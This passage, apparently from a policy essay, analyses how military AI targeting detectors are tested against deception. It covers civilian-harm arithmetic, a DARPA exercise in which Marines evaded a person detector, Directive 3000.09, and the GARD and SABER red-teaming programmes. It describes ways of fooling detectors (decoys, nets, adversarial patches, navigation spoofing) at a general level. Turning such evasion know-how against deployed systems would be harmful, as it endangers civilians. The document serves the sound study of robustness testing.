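On the road, missed and false detections can both injure bystanders, whereas a weapon that fails to detect a tank injures nobody at that moment. The closest military equivalent of a missed pedestrian would be a missed civilian. Kwik considers a hypothetical weapon that counts the civilians around a target and holds its fire if there are too many. If its detector overlooked a child, the child could die, as on the road. Driving crashes are more informative about counting civilians than about finding tanks, because driving software also has to detect ordinary people. An enemy could also trick such a weapon into counting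 civilians who aren't there, which would protect the target without hurting anyone.

A weapon's overall failure rate therefore doesn't determine how many civilians it harms. In two hypothetical campaigns of 100 strikes each, one in ten strikes on a real tank also injures a civilian.

- In the first campaign, 60 strikes hit dummies in empty fields and 40 hit tanks. The failure rate is 60 percent, and four strikes injure civilians.
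- In the second, ten strikes hit dummies parked between houses and 90 hit tanks. Eight of the strikes on dummies injure civilians, as do nine of the strikes on tanks. The failure rate is only 10 percent, but 17 strikes injure civilians.

More failures can also mean more harm. If the 60 dummies in the first campaign had stood between houses and strikes on them had caused injuries just as often, 52 of the 100 strikes would have injured civilians, and the failure rate would still have been 60 percent.

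## Are targeting systems tested against opponents who adapt?

American policy requires the armed forces to test autonomous weapons against enemies who adapt, but it leaves the design of those tests to officials. Very few results are public. One of the few public accounts of people freely trying to beat a military detector describes an attempt by eight Marines that involved a cardboard box.

### Somersaults, a box and a fir tree

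In his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*, Paul Scharre describes how DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested a robot with software for detecting people. For six days, engineers improved the software while Marines walked around in front of the robot. On the seventh day, they parked it in the middle of a traffic circle and challenged eight Marines to approach from a long way off and touch it undetected. All eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed himself in the branches of a fir tree.

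Two pairs of Marines shared a trick, so the eight attempts used at most six different methods. If we count six independent attempts, we can say with 95 percent confidence that such attempts succeed more than 61 percent of the time. If we count all eight as independent, the limit is 69 percent. Scharre doesn't report how often the software detected Marines who walked up to it without a trick, so we can't calculate how much the tricks helped. He also doesn't describe any second round in which engineers retrained the software on somersaults and boxes and the Marines had to find new tricks.

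The exercise was small, but it let people choose their own ways to make the software fail, and none of them needed to know anything about machine learning.

### What a proper test would count

Each mile a robotaxi drives is a new sample of the streets where it will work, so a longer record gives a more precise crash rate. Flying a targeting system repeatedly over the same truck under camouflage netting doesn't build up evidence in the same way, because an opponent may disguise the next truck differently.

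Testing against deception has to begin with a baseline that uses the same vehicles without disguise, at the same distances and in similar light. An opposing team then tries to defeat the detector within stated limits on time, money and knowledge. The team should choose its own methods, because testers tend to pick disguises they have already thought of. The test should include nets, mud and dummies as well as optimised patches, and each patch should have to work better than an ordinary sheet of the same size.

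After each round the developers retrain the detector and the team tries again. The results below are invented. They assume the detector sees 100 real targets, 50 dummies and 500 civilian vehicles in every round except the baseline, which has no dummies.

| Round | Real targets missed | Dummies attacked | Civilian vehicles attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deception | 10 | None present | 2 |
| Nets and dummies | 45 | 35 | 2 |
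| Same nets and dummies, after retraining | 15 | 10 | 10 |
| New nets and dummies, no further retraining | 40 | 30 | 10 |

The last round shows that the detector had mostly learned to recognise those particular nets and dummies. If the test had stopped after the third round, the retraining would have looked like a success, since total errors fell from 82 to 35. The retraining also multiplied attacks on civilian vehicles by five, which is not visible in the total.

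Large effects take few trials to detect. Testers need roughly 25 independent encounters in each condition for an 80 percent chance of telling a 10 percent miss rate from a 45 percent one, at the usual 5 percent significance level. Telling 10 percent from 20 percent takes about 200. Rare errors need more trials. Detecting the rise in attacks on civilian vehicles in the table, from 0.4 to 2 percent, with the same reliability would take about 700 vehicles in each condition. Something like road mileage is useful for measuring that error. An army could fly the detector over ordinary traffic for months with no weapon attached and count how often it flagged a van.

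### Directive 3000.09

The main American rule, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires testing to provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The 2012 version mentioned adaptive adversaries but not their countermeasures. However, it required testing to "ensure" that the weapon would work, and Scharre (2023) noted that "sufficient confidence" is a softer requirement. It is also more realistic, since no finite number of tests can ensure that a weapon will work against countermeasures an enemy has yet to invent.

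This requirement also covers semi-autonomous weapons, which attack targets that an operator has selected. A drone that steers itself into a truck its operator has picked would therefore need this testing, but not the extra approval by senior officials that many fully autonomous weapons need.

Parts of the directive resemble the rounds of an adaptive test. Testers must confirm that developers can quickly reprogram a weapon's algorithms on new data. After a weapon enters service, the armed forces must watch for changes in its surroundings that call for more testing. A modified version of an approved weapon needs a new senior review if officials expect countermeasures substantially different from those they considered before. But if the enemy changes its nets and the army doesn't modify the drone, the review rule doesn't apply, and only the monitoring would prompt another test.

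The directive makes senior officials responsible for setting test standards and minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. It does not require an opposing team that can choose its own methods, and it sets no number of trials or maximum failure rate. Some flexibility is reasonable in a policy that covers both missile interceptors and small drones, but it means "adaptive adversaries" could be anything from a team that chooses its own methods to a scripted exercise with one known type of camouflage.

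The directive defines failure broadly, including the effects of spoofing and decoys. But its requirement that designers minimise failures means reducing "unintended engagements", or attacks on people and objects that commanders did not intend to target, to an acceptable level while still achieving the mission. Hitting a family's van is clearly an unintended engagement, while missing a tank is not. Hitting a dummy tank is harder to classify, because the commander did intend to hit whatever looked like a tank there. A test report that followed this definition might count hits on dummies together with hits on vans, or leave out the dummies, and it could give missed targets much less attention.

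For AI, the directive also relies on a separate Pentagon plan, which defines "robust AI" and is supposed to make weapons resilient to adversarial attacks and spoofing. Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that 29 of the plan's 64 efforts were incomplete in April 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). The office responsible had filled three of its ten posts, and its working council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. An earlier GAO review, covered in *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025), found that the department's test policies did not fully match good practice in areas such as iterative testing, which repeated rounds against an opponent would require. Neither review shows that any particular weapon went untested.

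### A rewrite under way

A newer text may have replaced the 2023 directive. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum on 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update the directive and told it to review the text every year after that. A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defence secretary with concerns about a rushed update. He asked how the department would limit the risks if a revision compressed testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement over the use of force (Gallego, 2026). The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security published *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

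Annual review could help with deception, since camouflage in Ukraine changes far more often than once a decade. It would help much less if each revision gave the testers less time.

International texts cover this in less detail. NATO's 2021 principles for responsible use of AI call for testing within "explicit, well-defined use cases", almost the same words as one of the Pentagon's AI principles, but they do not mention an enemy. NATO's accompanying strategy does commit the alliance to protecting its AI from interference and manipulation. In the UN talks on autonomous weapons, states endorsed eleven guiding principles in 2019, one of which is to consider safeguards against "hacking or data spoofing" when developing or buying such weapons. That wording is about cyber security and would be hard to extend to physical decoys such as inflatable tanks. Neither set of principles requires testing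 against people trying to fool the weapon.

### GARD, a programme to build defences

DARPA first funded defences against deception, then funded attacks. The defensive programme was called Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD). DARPA (2019) announced it with the example of an altered stop sign that a self-driving car's software mistook for a 45 mph speed limit sign.

Earlier defences typically worked against only one kind of attack. GARD's researchers were to find defences that worked against broad categories of attack, and to develop a theory of why models are vulnerable. They also built a virtual testbed called Armory, which DARPA (2021) described as a way to try defences against known attacks in scenarios that researchers can alter. Armory makes results easier to repeat and compare. But defending against known attacks is the easier part of the problem, as Uesato and colleagues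 showed when they broke published defences with stronger attacks.

By 2024 DARPA's GARD programme was winding down. The Pentagon had requested $10 million for it in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). Matt Turek, a deputy director at DARPA, said that GARD had built "state-of-the-art defenses" against both physical attacks and noise patterns, and that the Pentagon's AI office had received some of the tools. He gave no error rates. The agency's summary, DARPA's *GARD*, lists the testbed, a software toolbox, pictures of physical adversarial patches and some training material, all available to outside researchers. It doesn't list a measured improvement in any military detector. GARD produced better tools for testing, but it is hard to tell from the public record whether any weapon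 is now harder to fool.

### SABER, a programme to attack

SABER, a program managed by US Army Lieutenant Colonel Nathaniel Bastian, is closer to an adaptive test. In *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, Bastian (2025) proposed building a model red team, a group that plays the enemy, to attack AI systems that could enter service within a few years. The red team can combine physical tricks, adversarial examples, hacking and electronic warfare, but the attack must cause the AI to make an error, so simply jamming a drone's radio link would not count.

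The first system is a self-driving ground vehicle that must cross rough terrain, and the second is a drone on reconnaissance or strike missions. Each gets nine months, with experiments at the end of months one, three, six and nine. The red team will receive varying amounts of information about its targets, according to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), a set of answers to bidders' questions. The results could therefore help show how much secrecy protects a weapon.

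Unlike crash records, the design includes a baseline. Testers measure each system's performance without an attack (B) and with one (N), and calculate:

P = N / B

If attacks slow the ground vehicle from 20 km/h to 5, P is 0.25. They then score the red team's effectiveness, R, by combining P with the time (T) and cost (C) of preparing the attack, each on a common scale:

R = 1 / (a × P + b × T + c × C)

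The weights a, b and c add up to one. R rises when P is lower or when the attack is quicker or cheaper. The plan uses the first experiment's score as the baseline and aims for a 40 percent increase by the fourth experiment.

This is a sensible way to judge attackers, who care about time and money, but a poor way to measure how often a weapon fails. Suppose the three weights are equal, P is 0.5, and T and C are both 0.8, which makes R about 1.43. If the red team reduces T and C to 0.5 without slowing the vehicle further, R rises to 2.0. The programme would meet its 40 percent goal even though the vehicle performed as well under attack as before.

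Average speed is also an odd measure of deception. A vehicle that stops for a false obstacle scores badly, while one that makes the more dangerous error of missing a real obstacle keeps its speed until it crashes.

For the drone, Bastian's slides list mission success as the measure without an attack and mission failure as the measure with one. The formula makes sense only if both are success rates, because otherwise a more damaging attack would lower the red team's score. Either way, a single rate for strike missions would not distinguish a drone that flew past a camouflaged launcher from one that hit a dummy or a bus. The testers could easily record these errors separately, and the slides do show a target beside a camouflaged vehicle and a decoy, but the published measures don't require them to.

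SABER also requires only the attackers to adapt. Its red team must improve from one experiment to the next, but the plan describes the systems the team attacks as already developed and schedules no retraining between experiments. The program may show how quickly attackers learn, but not how long a repair to those systems would remain effective.

SABER's results are still some way off. HigherGov, a database of government contracts, lists one two-year SABER contract that began in February 2026. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced another, worth $4 million, that includes field tests. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian described four months of preparation followed by nine months of work on the ground vehicle. Counting from February 2026, work on the drone would start around March 2027.

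Bastian also listed the lack of a suitable testing ground among the Pentagon's gaps, which supports Cummings's call for physical test ranges.

### Which figures are public

According to published figures, the Air Force's missile recogniser and Maven both performed poorly when conditions changed, but nobody was trying to fool either system. RAND did measure the effect of deception, using simulated radar reflectors, but it tested a research model on a computer.

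There appear to be no public figures that compare a fielded military detector's errors with and without enemy deception. DARPA supports this impression on its *SABER* page, where it writes that nobody has practically demonstrated adversarial attacks on AI in operational settings and that the security risks of battlefield AI are "largely unknown". However, DARPA was making the case for its own programme, and it was writing about attacks on AI rather than nets and dummies. Classified results may exist, but an agency with access to classified work would have little reason to call the risks unknown if good measurements were readily available.

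### Can a narrow task make up for weak testing?

Supporters of autonomous weapons can reply that a weapon need not handle everything a car does. A commander can send a drone to one stretch of desert, for one hour, to look for one kind of rocket launcher. Directive 3000.09 encourages this by requiring a weapon to complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else to stop or get an operator's input. Scharre notes that the limit on area was new in 2023.

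Narrowing the task makes ordinary failures less likely. Developers can collect pictures of one landscape and one launcher far more thoroughly than of every road in a country, and testers have fewer situations to cover. A weapon with such a narrow task could well have a lower ordinary miss rate than a robotaxi's detector, in which case the robotaxi's rate would overstate the weapon's accidental failures.

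How much narrowing helps against deception depends on the type of error. The invented detector described earlier flagged 18 of 20 real targets, 10 of 1,000 civilian objects and 32 of 40 decoys. If it were confined to an area with the same targets and decoys but only ten civilian objects, it would flag on average 0.1 civilian objects instead of ten, a reduction of 99 percent. It would still flag 32 decoys, so the share of its detections that are real targets would rise only from 30 percent to 36. Nets would hide the targets just as well as before.

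An enemy may also find a narrow weapon easier to plan against. If the drones attack only one type of launcher, a crew can concentrate on making its launcher look like something else, or build dummies of that type. If the drones search only one valley, the crew can move to the next, perhaps into a village where the commander's assumption about civilians no longer holds. A false navigation signal could also take the weapon outside its permitted area while its computer still registers it as inside, unless it can check its position some other way.

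Air defence is among the narrowest of these tasks, and the directive exempts some air-defence weapons from senior review if an operator supervises them and they defend a base or vehicle against incoming attacks. Yet the Patriot, which was used to shoot down aircraft and missiles, hit two friendly aircraft in 2003 without any enemy deceiving it. Confining a weapon works best where there is almost nothing else to hit, such as open sea far from shipping lanes. Even there, confinement does much more to protect civilians than to keep the army from wasting missiles on decoys.
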